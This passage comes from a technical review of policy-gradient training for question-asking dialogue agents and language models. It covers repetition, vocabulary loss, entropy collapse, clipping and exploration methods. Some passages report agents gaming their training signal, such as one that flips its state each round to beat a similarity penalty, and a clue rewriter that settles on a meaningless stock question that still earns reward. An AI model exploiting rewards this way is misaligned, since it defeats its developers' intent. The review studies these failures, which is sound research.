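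Their earlier attempt, which failed, minimised the cosine similarity of successive states. This measure is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The network learned large constant terms that reversed the state's direction every round without changing its length. If the state goes from $s$ to $-s$ and back to $s$, successive states have the lowest possible similarity, but the first and third are identical. The agent therefore asked the same questions in alternating rounds.

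The final version has a similar loophole, since a state that alternates between two lengths would also score well. Murahari and colleagues checked for this and found that the model repeated a question two rounds later in about 15 percent of cases (2,490 of roughly 16,500 pairs), compared with about 22 percent for the supervised model without the penalty. They think such a specific trick is hard to learn when there are so many possible questions.

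The more varied questions were also more useful. Both agents with the penalty identified the hidden picture better than the REINFORCE agent without it, and people rated the dialogues of the REINFORCE agent with the penalty as more consistent, fluent and detailed. But the answerer was no better at answering questions from people.

### Better language takes longer to learn

Testoni and Bernardi re-evaluated the two agents trained with the penalty and found at least one repeat in 93.01 percent of games before reward training and 81.17 percent after it. The penalty still applied during reward training, so it, rather than REINFORCE, may have caused the drop. They probably used beam search both times, because the overlap scores exactly match those of Murahari and colleagues. Success did not improve. The agent's prediction placed the hidden picture ahead of 95.2 percent of the candidates before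 reward training and 94.89 percent after it.

ReCap, a purely supervised agent, did better on both measures. It repeated a question in 55.37 percent of games and ranked the hidden picture above 96.76 percent of the candidates. Unlike the other agents, ReCap processes the description and the dialogue in separate networks before combining them, although this is not the only difference.

Testoni and Bernardi also followed supervised models through training on three games: GuessWhat?!, GuessWhich, and a text game in which two players look for a friend they have in common. They combined several measures, including repetition and vocabulary, into one score for how much a model's language differed from people's. In all three games, success peaked early, while the language kept becoming more human. A developer who keeps the version with the highest success therefore gets a model with poorer language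 than it would have had after more supervised training, and any reward training starts from that model.

It is less certain whether richer language would help an agent win. The joint supervised model won 52.1 percent of GuessWhat?! games with its own questions, while its Guesser was right in 60.6 percent of games when given human dialogues. Replacing the human answers with the Oracle's lowered that figure by only 2.5 points, so most of the human dialogues' advantage came from the questions.

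Rare words may partly explain the repetition. More than half of the vocabulary appears fewer than 15 times in the training dialogues, and models mostly use very frequent words. In the 10% of test games where people used at least one rare word, the model's success with its own questions was 8.3 points below its average. But those games are also harder. They have more objects, including more of the same kind as the target, and people needed 7.8 turns instead of 4.7. With human dialogues, which contain the rare words, the model fell 13.8 points below its average. It apparently struggled both to understand and to produce these words.

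An agent can sometimes win without rare words. In one printed game, a person asks whether a sandwich has an orange toothpick in it, and the model picks the wrong object after reading that dialogue. It wins when it asks its own question, "Is it on the right?" In another game, the model asks about pizza but never about pancakes or eggs, and loses. Testoni and Bernardi conclude that better use of rare words could raise success in GuessWhat?!, which is plausible, but they did not train a model that uses more of them.

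### A better memory for answers

In the original GuessWhat?! agent, the image features stay the same throughout the game, and each answer is a single word following a much longer question. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Answer-Driven Visual State Estimator for Goal-Oriented Visual Dialogue*, argue that answers therefore have too little influence on what the agent asks next. If so, giving the agent a better record of the answers should reduce repetition even with the same reward and update rule.

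Pang and Wang (2019), in *Visual Dialogue State Tracking for Question Generation*, built such an agent. An object detector picks out 36 regions of the picture, and the agent keeps a weight for each one, starting at 1/36, or 0.0278. After each answer, it compares the question and answer with the regions and computes a new set of weights, $\hat{m}_j$. It multiplies the old weights by these and rescales the products to sum to 1:

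$$m_j = \mathrm{norm}(m_{j-1} \cdot \hat{m}_j)$$

In one game, the agent asks "is it food?", gets a no, and lowers the weight of a pizza from 0.0278 to 0.0029. It then scales each region's description by its weight and generates the next question from the differences between regions. The "no" therefore changes the question generator's visual input, and the agent doesn't have to recover the answer from a long string of words.

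Pang and Wang kept REINFORCE and the win-or-lose reward. Their agent repeated a question in 21.9 percent of games with eight questions, compared with 96.47 percent for the original REINFORCE agent and 52.19 percent for the cooperative model. It won 66.8 percent of games on new pictures with sampling and 67.5 percent with beam search, so it did not share the original agent's weakness under beam search. During reward training it went through the training pictures 500 times, compared with 80 for the original agent, so long training with REINFORCE and a win-or-lose reward evidently doesn't have to end in constant repetition.

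The experiment doesn't isolate the memory's effect, though, because the new agent also had better picture features. Removing the updated weights lowered its success with five questions from 63.9 to 60.1 percent, still above the original agent's 56.5 percent. Xu and colleagues found something similar with a stricter rule, which keeps attention on the regions a question refers to after a yes and moves it to the others after a no. Their agent won 69.9 percent of games with the rule and 68.2 percent without it. Neither group measured repetition with the memory removed. Pang and Wang give only one repetition figure, apparently for the agent after reward training, so it's unclear whether the reward raised or lowered the rate.

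The better memory did not make the agent's strategy more varied either. In 67.9 percent of its games, the agent asked about kinds of object until it got a yes, then asked about attributes, mostly location, until the end. Only 22.4 percent of human dialogues follow this pattern.

### What inheritance cannot explain

The original agent's loss of vocabulary is the clearest effect that can be attributed to reward training, because the supervised model still had the missing words. The shift towards location questions is another. The supervised model rarely asked about colour, and the REINFORCE agent almost never did.

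In GuessWhich, reward training hardly changed the number of different questions the agent asked, even though a repeated question that doesn't improve the prediction immediately gets a reward of about zero. The update that Murahari and colleagues give for this game multiplies $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ by the reward alone, without a baseline. A reward of zero therefore produces no update, so a useless repeat becomes less probable only if rewards make other questions more probable.

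## How policy-gradient updates favour questions that are already common

The REINFORCE update rule may partly explain why the original GuessWhat?! agent lost more than half of its vocabulary and asked mostly about location after reward training. REINFORCE updates the agent based on the questions it asks, which are mostly those it was already likely to ask. A common question that works fairly well can therefore become more likely faster than a rare one that works better.

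### The arithmetic of a softmax policy

Suppose an agent chooses between a few complete questions and keeps one adjustable score $\theta(a)$ for each question $a$. The softmax function, which language models also use to choose words, turns the scores into probabilities:

$$\pi(a) = \frac{e^{\theta(a)}}{\sum_b e^{\theta(b)}}$$

The expected reward is $\bar r = \sum_b \pi(b)\, r(b)$, where $r(b)$ is the success rate of question $b$. A small increase in $\theta(a)$ raises $\pi(a)$ at the rate $\pi(a)(1-\pi(a))$ and lowers every other $\pi(b)$ at the rate $\pi(a)\pi(b)$. Adding up the effects on the expected reward gives a formula that Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, take as their starting point:

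$$\frac{\partial \bar r}{\partial \theta(a)} = \pi(a)\,\big(r(a) - \bar r\big)$$

Policy gradient changes each score in proportion to this quantity. A question's score rises if the question does better than average, but the size of the increase also depends on how probable the question already is.

This invented example has three questions, whose average success rate is 0.44. The last two columns show the changes from a small step, per unit of learning rate.

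| Question | Probability | Success rate | Change in score | Change in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0.60 | 0.5 | +0.036 | +0.0185 |
| Best | 0.05 | 0.7 | +0.013 | +0.0004 |
| Poor | 0.35 | 0.3 | −0.049 | −0.0189 |

The common question's score rises almost three times as fast as the best question's. Its probability rises about 47 times as fast, so nearly all the probability that the poor question loses goes to the common one.

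This advantage is temporary. The average in this example equals 0.5 plus 0.2 times the difference between the probabilities of the best and the poor question. Once the best question is more probable than the poor one, the average exceeds 0.5, and the score of the common question starts to fall. If training stops before that point, the agent ends up with the second-best question.

The formula also predicts that the agent will lose variety when several questions are equally good. Suppose two questions succeed equally often and have probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, while a third succeeds less often and has the remaining 0.6. The score of the more common good question rises three times as fast as that of the rarer one. This widens the gap between them, so the more common question's score rises even faster relative to the rarer one's. With very small steps, the difference $e^{-\theta(\text{rarer})}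 - e^{-\theta(\text{more common})}$ stays constant, which caps the rarer question's score but not the more common one's. The more common question's probability therefore approaches 1, although very slowly, and the agent loses an equally good question without succeeding more often.

In practice, an agent estimates these changes from samples. In a batch of 64, a question with a probability of 0.001 is absent about 94 percent of the time. In those batches, wins with other questions lower its probability. When it appears and leads to a win, its probability rises by a large amount. Over many batches, the average change matches the formula.

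The averaging takes longer when the right question depends on the picture. Strub and colleagues went through the training pictures 80 times. If the agent had a 0.001 probability of opening with a certain question on a particular picture, there was a 92 percent chance that it never tried that opening there. The agent could still learn about the question from similar pictures, because the same network handles all of them.

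The formula fits the agent's shift towards location questions, which were already the most common type in the supervised design, but it can't show why colour questions almost vanished. They may have been good questions that were too rare to gain much, or they may have done badly because the Oracle has no information about colour.

### Slow learning and permanent failure

An agent that still prefers the second-best question after training may have needed more time, or it may have been unable to recover. Mathematicians have studied both possibilities in very simple settings.

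With exact gradients, plain policy gradient always finds the best option in the end. Mei and colleagues proved this for a single choice between options with fixed rewards from 0 to 1, one score per option and a learning rate of 0.4. Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, state the result as a bound on the shortfall after $t$ updates:

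$$r(a^*) - \bar r_t \le \frac{5}{c^2\, t}$$

Here $a^*$ is the best option and $c$ is the lowest probability it has at any point in training. If three options start out equally probable, $c$ is at least 1/3, and 450 updates guarantee a shortfall of at most 0.1. If the best option's probability falls to 0.05, the same guarantee takes 20,000 updates. Training can be much faster than the bound, but the earlier paper also proves that the shortfall can't shrink faster than in proportion to $1/t$.

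Small differences in the starting probabilities can greatly slow learning. In one experiment, three options gave rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, and the worst one started with a probability of 0.94. When the best option started at 0.05 and the second-best at 0.01, the policy was close to the optimum after 100 updates. When those two probabilities were swapped, the policy first moved towards the second-best option and needed more than 7,000 updates to get away from it. Near the second-best option, the average reward is close to 0.9, so the best option is only 0.1 better than average, and its low probability makes the updates towards it even smaller.

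The theorem also covers tasks with several steps, but only if training starts in every possible situation some of the time. A game of GuessWhat?! always starts with an empty dialogue, so it doesn't meet this condition. The constant $c$ can also become exponentially small as the number of situations grows, and a dialogue has an enormous number of them.

When gradients are estimated from samples, some methods can also fail permanently. Mei and colleagues compared plain policy gradient with natural policy gradient, the prototype for PPO and related methods. With exact gradients, the natural version adds $\eta\, r(a)$ to each score, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. This increase doesn't depend on the current probability, so the best of the three invented questions would gain the most from the first update onward, and the shortfall would shrink exponentially.

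When the agent learns from samples, the ranking of the two methods reverses. The natural version adds $\eta\, r(a)/\pi(a)$ to the score of the sampled option and nothing to the others. Since rewards in this analysis are positive, picking any option, even a bad one, raises its score. After an unlucky run of picks, a worse option can become so probable that the agent never tries anything else. The paper proves that this happens with positive probability, while plain policy gradient converges to the best option.

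Whether an agent can get stuck on one option depends on how quickly the training method commits to it. Suppose an agent picks the same option every time. The probability left for the alternatives shrinks roughly like $1/t$ with plain policy gradient, and like $e^{-ct}$ for some positive constant $c$ with natural policy gradient. The chance of never trying an alternative is the product of the option's probabilities over all steps. With plain policy gradient, the factors behave like $1 - 1/t$ and the product is zero, so the agent will eventually return to the alternatives. With natural policy gradient, the factors behave like $1 - e^{-ct}$ and the product is positive, so the agent can get stuck forever.

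Mei and colleagues show that this is a general trade-off. If a method commits to the best option no faster than to at least one worse option, it can't both reach the optimum with certainty and converge faster than $1/t$. They suggest this is why the same algorithm can succeed or fail depending on the random seed. Their results assume that each option always gives the same reward, and they left open how PPO's limits on update size affect the trade-off.

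The baseline also affects which option the policy settles on, as well as how noisy the updates are. In *Beyond variance reduction*, Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) tested natural policy gradient on two options that paid 1 and 0, with the baseline fixed at −1. Even the option that paid 0 then counted as better than expected. They ran 100 trials at each of three step sizes, and the share that settled on that option rose from 5 to 14 to 22 percent as the step size increased.

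Their next test had three options with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, and the policy initially had only a 0.6 percent chance of choosing the best one. The researchers compared two baselines that produced the same variance. With the lower one, some of the 15 runs settled on the 0.7 option. With the higher one, all of them reached the best option. Using the policy's expected reward as the baseline also led every run to the best option. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) later proved that with this baseline, natural policy gradient converges to the optimum at a rate of $1/t$, because the baseline makes the updates less aggressive, even though their variance remains unbounded.

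The GuessWhat?! agents of Strub and colleagues and of Zhao and Tresp used plain REINFORCE with an estimate of the expected reward as the baseline. For that combination, the theorems suggest that the main danger is slow learning. They don't rule out permanent failure in the real game, where the same question can lead to a win one time and a loss the next, and where all situations share one network. Whether learning is slow or fails permanently may not matter much in practice, because training stops long before the guarantees apply.

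### The dispute over machine translation

Researchers in machine translation disagreed about whether models trained by policy gradient learn much from the reward. In *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) claimed that policy gradient mostly strengthens preferences the supervised model already has.

They began by simulating a single word choice, using the word probabilities of a trained translation model with a vocabulary of 30,715 tokens. The correct token earned a reward of 2, the ten initially most probable tokens earned 1, and all others earned 0. REINFORCE made the correct token the most probable within 100,000 steps only if it had started in second place. If it had started below fourth place, its probability hardly rose even after a million steps. In the full translation model, the correct token was outside the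 top three about half the time.

Choshen and colleagues then trained the full model to translate German into English. The average entropy of its word choices fell from 3.45 to 2.82, and its score on BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale up to 100, rose from 30.31 to 30.73. When they replaced the reward with a constant 1 for every translation, BLEU still rose to 30.72, so the gain apparently didn't depend on what the reward measured.

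Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, replied that the model had little left to learn, since the reward came from the same data as its supervised training. They tested this case and one in which the model had to adapt to a new collection of texts. The table gives BLEU scores with a beam size of five.

| | Familiar texts | New texts |
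|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 34.12 | 20.35 |
| Policy gradient, constant reward | 34.13 | 20.35 |
| Policy gradient, real reward | 34.24 | 22.62 |
| The same, with the average reward as baseline | 34.40 | 24.53 |
| Minimum risk training | 34.68 | 27.08 |

Minimum risk training, a related method, compares five translations of each sentence with one another. On new texts, the model clearly learned from the real reward but not from the constant reward. The baseline helped because it allows negative updates, which lower the probability of poor translations. Some correct words also rose from very low ranks, particularly when training used a higher sampling temperature.

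However, both groups found sharpening. Every version of policy gradient tested in the reply made the most probable words more probable. On new texts, the constant reward sharpened the model more than the real reward did, without improving its translations. So the sharpening doesn't explain the gains in BLEU, but it seems to be a regular side effect of the method.

GuessWhat?! is closer to the case with new texts, because imitation gives the question generator no information about which dialogues win. The earlier comparison of decoding methods only partly supports this reading. It suggests that the agent learned from the reward, but that sharpening also contributed to its higher success rate.

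### Entropy loss in language models

Current language models show the same sharpening, and researchers now have a formula for it. Cui and colleagues published it in 2025, and *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) restates it. In a given context, the change in entropy is approximately minus the covariance between each word's log-probability and the change in its score. For plain policy gradient, the change in score is the learning rate $\eta$ times $\pi(a)A(a)$, where the advantage $A(a)$ is the word's reward minus the average. This gives

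$$\Delta H \approx -\eta\; \mathrm{Cov}_{a \sim \pi}\big(\log \pi(a),\; \pi(a) A(a)\big)$$

The covariance is positive when the words that gain score are mostly those that were already probable. In the three-question example it is 0.0092, so the first update lowers the entropy from its initial value of 0.82 nats.

According to *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026), rewarding a word lowers the entropy if the word's probability is above $e^{-H}$ and raises it if the probability is below. The threshold in the example is about 0.44, so rewarding the common question, at 0.60, reduces variety, and rewarding the best one, at 0.05, increases it. Punishing a word has the opposite effect, so variety also falls when training punishes a rare word. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR from a Gradient-Preserving Perspective*,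 tested the four combinations of rewarding or punishing common or rare words in separate training runs, and entropy moved in the predicted direction each time.

*Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) reports that the covariance formula fits very closely. Across 44 intervals between saved versions of a model, it predicted the direction of the change 42 times, with a median error of 12.7 percent in the size. Formulas of this kind usually assume that changing one word's score barely affects the others, as *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) explains. A real network doesn't adjust its word scores independently, so the formula is only an approximation.

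Low entropy also slows further learning. Chen and colleagues cite a proof that, without measures to control entropy, the size of the policy gradient is at most twice the entropy. A nearly certain policy can therefore hardly change, even if it has settled on the wrong answer. *R3* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem in GRPO, where very similar answers in a group often earn identical rewards, and the model then learns almost nothing from them.

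Cui and colleagues went further and fitted a curve that links a model's performance $R$ to its entropy $H$:

$$R = -a\, e^{H} + b$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the setting. If the curve held generally, every improvement in a model's performance would come with a loss of entropy, and performance could not exceed $b - a$, the value at zero entropy.

Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, found that a model can improve without losing entropy. They used GRPO to train a seven-billion-parameter model on about 17,000 mathematics problems. With ordinary training, the model's entropy collapsed and its score on a mathematics competition soon levelled off. When they added an entropy bonus that kept entropy near its original level, the score continued to rise and ended higher. The correlation between entropy and performance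 over the course of training also varied by task. It was −0.89 for programming and +0.63 for following instructions. However, lower entropy was closely associated with more similar answers.

A fall in entropy can even be harmless. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, separate a model's entropy into parts. If a share $\rho$ of its answers is correct, then

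$$H = h(\rho) + \rho\, H_{\text{correct}} + (1-\rho)\, H_{\text{wrong}}$$

where $h(\rho)$ is the entropy of being right or wrong, and the other two entropies measure the variety among correct and among wrong answers. Suppose these are 2 bits and 6 bits. If accuracy rises from 40 to 60 percent and nothing else changes, total entropy falls from 5.4 to 4.6 bits, although the correct answers are as varied as before. In the models that Huang and colleagues trained, wrong answers usually had several times the entropy of correct ones.

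The same could happen in GuessWhat?!. Some of the words that disappeared may have appeared mostly in losing dialogues. Counting the vocabulary of winning dialogues separately, before and after reward training, would show how much useful variety the agent lost.

### Clipping and sampling noise

Unlike plain REINFORCE, PPO and GRPO also lose entropy through clipping, which limits how far a word's probability can move. With the usual limit of 20 percent, a word with a probability of 0.6 can gain 0.12 before the incentive to raise it further disappears, while a word with a probability of 0.01 can gain only 0.002. The upper limit therefore slows the rise of rare words that turn out to be good.

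Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, separated the effects of the two limits. Clipping the updates that raise a word's probability lowers entropy, and clipping the updates that lower it raises entropy. Jin and colleagues saw the same pattern when they varied the limits:

| Limit on increases | Limit on decreases | Effect on entropy |
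|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | Collapsed |
| 28% | 20% | Rose during training |
| 20% | 28% | Collapsed the most |
| 20% | 12% | Fell less than with the usual limits |
| None | None | Fell, but stayed higher than in all runs except the one with the 28% limit on increases |

In the last row, entropy also fell without clipping, so clipping isn't the only cause. Jin and colleagues attribute most of the drop in entropy to words with a positive advantage, which fits the idea that rewards mostly reinforce what is already probable.

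They also found that reusing each batch for up to four updates made entropy fall faster under the usual limits. Reusing batches raised the reward in training but improved average accuracy on similar test problems by less than one percentage point, and it reduced the number of problems the model solved at least once in 64 attempts. Training on less varied problems also lowered entropy. A model trained on about 600 problems performed about as well as one trained on all 17,000, so a developer who looks only at accuracy can miss a drop in variety.

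Random sampling can reduce entropy even when the reward contains no information. Suppose a policy chooses between two questions with equal probability, so its entropy is 1 bit, and both questions earn the same reward. Without a baseline, whichever question is sampled becomes more probable. After one update, the split might be 60 to 40 or 40 to 60, with equal chance. The average probability of each question is still 0.5, but the entropy is 0.97 bits in either case. The next update starts from the uneven split, so entropy tends to keep falling.

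Huang and colleagues proved a general version of this result. If the expected update is zero but individual updates vary, entropy falls on average, though a single update can still raise it. This requires entropy to be a concave function of the network's parameters along the possible updates, meaning that the entropy midway between two parameter settings is at least the average of the entropies at those settings.

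In line with the theorem, the model's entropy fell in a test that gave every answer a reward of −1. This is surprising because each update made the sampled answer less probable, and common answers were sampled most often, so the model might have been expected to become more varied. Occasional large drops in entropy outweighed the more frequent small increases.

This effect probably contributed to the translation results with constant rewards. In simulations, Choshen and colleagues found that a single update with a constant reward lowered average entropy from 2.9 to 2.85, even though the expected change in every score was zero. The effect is another reason to use a baseline. Huang and colleagues found that entropy fell more slowly in training runs that used the usual ways of computing advantages than in runs that didn't, and the final training reward was similar.

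Plain REINFORCE on GuessWhat?! has sampling noise but no clipping. Its baseline removes some of the noise, but much remains because each whole dialogue gets a single win-or-lose result. No one has measured how much of the agent's lost vocabulary comes from noise and how much from the reward. Training a copy of the agent with random rewards would help separate the two.

### When entropy rises instead

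Most of this work on entropy concerns models that answer a mathematics problem in a single response, and entropy can behave differently in agents that act over many turns. *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (Li, Im and Li, 2026) trained language models on simulated household tasks and online shopping, and found that entropy fell at first, rose sharply, then repeatedly fell and rose.

They explain the cycle as follows:

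1. The agent learns the required format for its actions, such as the syntax of a tool call. Probability moves from many malformed attempts to a small set of valid ones, and entropy falls.
2. The valid attempts now look very similar inside the network, whether they succeed or fail. An update that lowers the probability of a failed attempt also lowers that of the similar successful ones. Probability spreads to other outputs, and entropy rises.
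3. The more varied attempts are easier for the network to tell apart, so punishing failures does less damage to successes. The agent concentrates on successful attempts again, which makes its attempts more similar and prepares the next rise.

Li and colleagues sampled 1,024 attempts at various points in training and found that, while entropy was rising, the agent produced more duplicated sentences and more often chose product features that the web page didn't offer. These habits could persist after entropy fell again and accumulate over several cycles.

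To test their explanation, the researchers added a term to the training objective that pushes apart the network's internal representations of correct and incorrect attempts. With GRPO, this raised the average success rate of a seven-billion-parameter model by 2.81 percentage points on the household tasks and 3.13 points on shopping. A Llama model whose training had collapsed to a success rate of zero reached 79.69 percent with the added term. These improvements support the idea that similar attempts interfere with each other, although the term might also help in other ways.

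GuessWhat?! dialogues also run over several turns, and winning and losing dialogues often share most of their questions, so the same interference could occur. However, the game has no strict action format to start the cycle. If repetition arises this way, making the agent's choices more random might not reduce it.

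## Experiments that make the agent explore more

If an agent settles on stock questions because it rarely tries anything else, making it explore more should raise its success rate and vary its questions. Zhao and Tresp (2018) tested this on GuessWhat?! in *Improving Goal-Oriented Visual Dialog Agents via Advanced Recurrent Nets* by changing the temperature at which the agent samples its words during reward training.

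### Three ways to set the temperature

A temperature $\tau$ flattens or sharpens the policy $\pi$ into $\pi_\tau$, whose probabilities are proportional to $\pi^{1/\tau}$. In the earlier example, a temperature of 1.5 changes the probability of the common question from 0.60 to about 0.53, the best question from 0.05 to about 0.10, and the poor question from 0.35 to about 0.37. The agent then tries the best question about twice as often, but it also tries the poor one slightly more, because the formula does not depend on reward.

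Zhao and Tresp built three variants:

- The single variant uses one temperature, 1.5, throughout training.
- The parallel variant samples dialogues at 1.0 and at 1.5 and adds up the updates from both.
- The dynamic variant sets a new temperature between 0.5 and 1.5 for every word.

The dynamic variant looks up the policy's most probable next word, $w^*$, and computes

$$\tau_t = \tau_{\min} + (\tau_{\max} - \tau_{\min})\, \frac{s(w^*) - s_{\min}}{s_{\max} - s_{\min}}$$

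The score $s$ is adapted from tf-idf, a measure used in document search. It combines the number of times the agent has produced the word during training with the total number of dialogues. Because that total is the same for every word, the temperature in effect depends on the word's count. It is close to 1.5 if the agent uses the favourite word constantly and close to 0.5 if the agent has hardly ever used it. The lower temperature makes the agent more likely to choose the word.

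The agent in these tests was stronger than the original one. Its question generator learned one question at a time, and its Guesser stored each question and answer separately and picked out the relevant ones. Both parts learned from the reward. During training, the agent went through the pictures 80 times and could ask up to eight questions per game. It chose greedily during testing.

| Agent | Success on new pictures (%) |
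|---|---|
| New models after supervised training only | 48.77 |
| Older REINFORCE agent, rebuilt by Zhao and Tresp | 62.61 |
| With the new question generator | 63.47 |
| With the new Guesser as well | 68.32 |
| With the Guesser also learning from reward | 69.66 |
| The same, single temperature | 69.76 |
| The same, parallel temperatures | 73.86 |
| The same, dynamic temperature | 74.31 |

### "Car", "vehicle" and "truck"

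Zhao and Tresp show two games played by both the REINFORCE agent and the agent trained with the dynamic temperature. In one of them, the target is a truck among many cars. The REINFORCE agent asks its first four questions about location, then asks "Is it person?", "Is it ball?" and "Is it bat?" (all no), and finally "Is it car?". The Oracle answers yes, and the Guesser picks the wrong object. The dynamic-temperature agent asks "Is it a person?" (no), "Is it a vehicle?" (yes) and "Is it a truck?" (yes), uses its other five questions for location, and wins.

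Zhao and Tresp argue that asking about "vehicle" and then "truck" gives the Guesser much more information than asking only about "car". That seems right, but the Oracle also contributed to losing the game by answering yes to "car" when the object was a truck.

In the other game, the target is one of several giraffes. The dynamic agent asks "In the left half?" (yes), "Is it to the left of photo?" (yes) and later "In the left in photo?" (no). Zhao and Tresp interpret this as a search that narrows from three giraffes to the second from the left. But the three questions mean nearly the same thing. The Oracle also told the REINFORCE agent that the target was not "in left", apparently about the same giraffe. The dynamic agent may have learned which wordings get useful answers from this Oracle, or the Oracle may answer inconsistently.

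The REINFORCE agent's first five questions are the same in both games: left, front, right, middle, person. The dynamic agent's opening questions fit the pictures better, since it asks about a giraffe straight away when there are giraffes. But once it knows the category, it also asks about the front, the left half and the middle in the same order in both games, and in the truck game it asks about the middle twice.

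Zhao and Tresp conclude from these dialogues that tempering produces longer and more informative sentences. They give no vocabulary counts, repetition rates or average question lengths, so the printed examples are the only evidence of the effect on language.

### Did exploration cause the gain?

The single variant is the most direct test of whether more randomness helps, and it gained only 0.1 points. With roughly 23,000 games on the test pictures, a success rate near 70 percent has a standard error of about 0.3 points, so neither this gain nor the difference between the parallel and dynamic variants is distinguishable from zero.

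Gains of four points or more are too large to come from the choice of test games, but they could be partly due to luck in training. Zhao and Tresp report one figure per method, with no repeated runs or error bars. The older agent's original code scored 60.3 percent and their rebuilt version scored 2.3 points higher, so implementation details can account for about half of a four-point gain.

Besides changing the temperature, the parallel variant plays more games for each update, which makes the update less noisy, and adds the updates instead of averaging them, which makes the steps larger. Running plain REINFORCE with twice as many games and the same larger steps would show how much of the four points comes from temperature, but Zhao and Tresp don't report this run.

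The dynamic variant needs no extra games, so its gain of 4.65 points is the best evidence for tempering. It flattens the probabilities when the most probable word is overused, but sharpens them when that word is rare, which reduces exploration. A policy just beginning to prefer "truck" would therefore settle on it sooner than under REINFORCE. The result supports discouraging overused words more than it supports randomness in general.

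There is also a mismatch in the update. REINFORCE follows the gradient of the expected reward only if the words come from the same policy whose log-probability it differentiates. All three variants sample from $\pi_\tau$ but differentiate $\log \pi$, without weighting the samples to correct for this. For a single choice with one score per option, the average change in the score of option $a$ is

$$\pi_\tau(a)\,\big(r(a) - \bar r_\tau\big) + \big(\pi_\tau(a) - \pi(a)\big)\big(\bar r_\tau - b\big)$$

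Here $r(a)$ is the option's success rate, $\bar r_\tau$ is the expected reward when sampling at temperature $\tau$, and $b$ is the baseline. If the baseline equals $\bar r_\tau$, the second term disappears. In the three-question example, the best question's score then rises by 0.026 per unit of learning rate, twice as fast as with REINFORCE. The common question's score rises by 0.028 instead of 0.036. Correcting the mismatch would restore the ordinary average update and remove this advantage, so leaving it uncorrected may be part of why tempering works.

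The second term is less helpful. Zhao and Tresp's baseline is the average success rate over all games, so on an easy picture $\bar r_\tau$ is above $b$, and training raises the scores of all options that the temperature made more likely, including bad ones. On a hard picture, training lowers their scores. Because the agent samples at temperature 1.5, it also learns how well a word works when fairly random words follow, whereas in the test it always continues with the most probable word.

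The Guesser complicates the comparison further because it learns from the question generator's dialogues. More varied dialogues may have trained a better Guesser. Testing each question generator with the same frozen Guesser would have separated this effect from any improvement in the questions.

### A bonus for keeping options open

Tempering only changes how the agent samples, whereas an entropy bonus changes the training objective. Buck, Bulian and colleagues (2017) used one in *Ask the Right Questions* to deal with an extreme collapse. Their agent rewrites a clue from the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and passes it to a question-answering program that the agent can't change. The reward is the overlap between the program's answer and the correct one, and the agent learns by REINFORCE, using the average reward for that clue as the baseline.

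Without an entropy bonus, the agent could end up asking the same meaningless question for every clue. This still earned a decent reward because the question-answering program extracts its answer from search results and has a strong prior on what an answer looks like, whatever the question. Buck and colleagues therefore added the entropy of the word choices to the objective, with a weight of 0.001. They write that this "typically fixes" the behaviour but that too much weight can produce random policies. They don't report how often the collapse occurred with and without the bonus.

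The final agent's questions did depend on the clue. After preprocessing, one clue read "gandhi deeply influenced count wrote war peace". The supervised rewriter turned it into "Who influenced count wrote war?", and the trained agent turned it into "What is name gandhi gandhi influence wrote peace peace?". On test clues, the program scored 36.8 (out of 100) with the trained agent's best rewrite, 31.0 with the supervised rewriter's and 34.6 with the clue itself.

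Even with the bonus, 99.8 percent of the trained agent's top rewrites began with "What is name". Only nine of the supervised rewriter's roughly 13,400 top rewrites had begun that way. Reward training can therefore turn a rare phrase into a stock phrase, as well as strengthen phrases that are already common. Buck and colleagues suspect that the phrase suits the program because almost all the answers are names.

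*TRE* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) explains why such a bonus can help with short texts and damage long ones. A language model chooses from about 150,000 tokens, and very few of them make sense at any point. By spreading probability, the bonus shifts some of it to tokens that make no sense. If these tokens have a combined probability of $\varepsilon$ at every step, the chance of writing $T$ tokens without choosing one of them is $(1-\varepsilon)^T$. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the model has a 91 percent chance of avoiding them in a full GuessWhat?! game of eight twelve-word questions, but less than a 2 percent chance in a 4,096-token solution to a mathematics problem.

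Their experiments with PPO and a model of 1.5 billion parameters fit this account. A weak bonus improved accuracy on mathematics problems when answers were limited to 512 tokens, but every bonus they tried reduced accuracy when the limit was 4,096 tokens or more. On Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver forms an equation from given numbers, the strongest bonus lowered the success rate by 30 percentage points with a limit of 32 tokens. With a limit of 512, it lowered the rate by 64.1 points, from 64.12 percent to nearly zero. To avoid this, Huang and colleagues apply the bonus only to the most plausible tokens, for example the top two, which worked better than both plain PPO and the ordinary bonus.

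As described in the previous section, Jin and colleagues improved mathematics scores with an entropy bonus that held entropy near its starting level. A bonus with a fixed weight has no such target, so it may keep raising entropy when the policy is already varied enough.

### Asking about what the agent is unsure of

Abbasnejad, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *What's to know?*, directed exploration towards words whose value the network was unsure of. They ran the question generator several times for each word, randomly switching off half of the network's internal units each time. The mean of the resulting scores, $\hat\mu(w)$, estimates how good a word is, and their standard deviation, $\hat\sigma(w)$, how uncertain that estimate is. During training, the agent chose the word with the highest value of

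$$\hat\mu(w) + \beta\, \hat\sigma(w)$$

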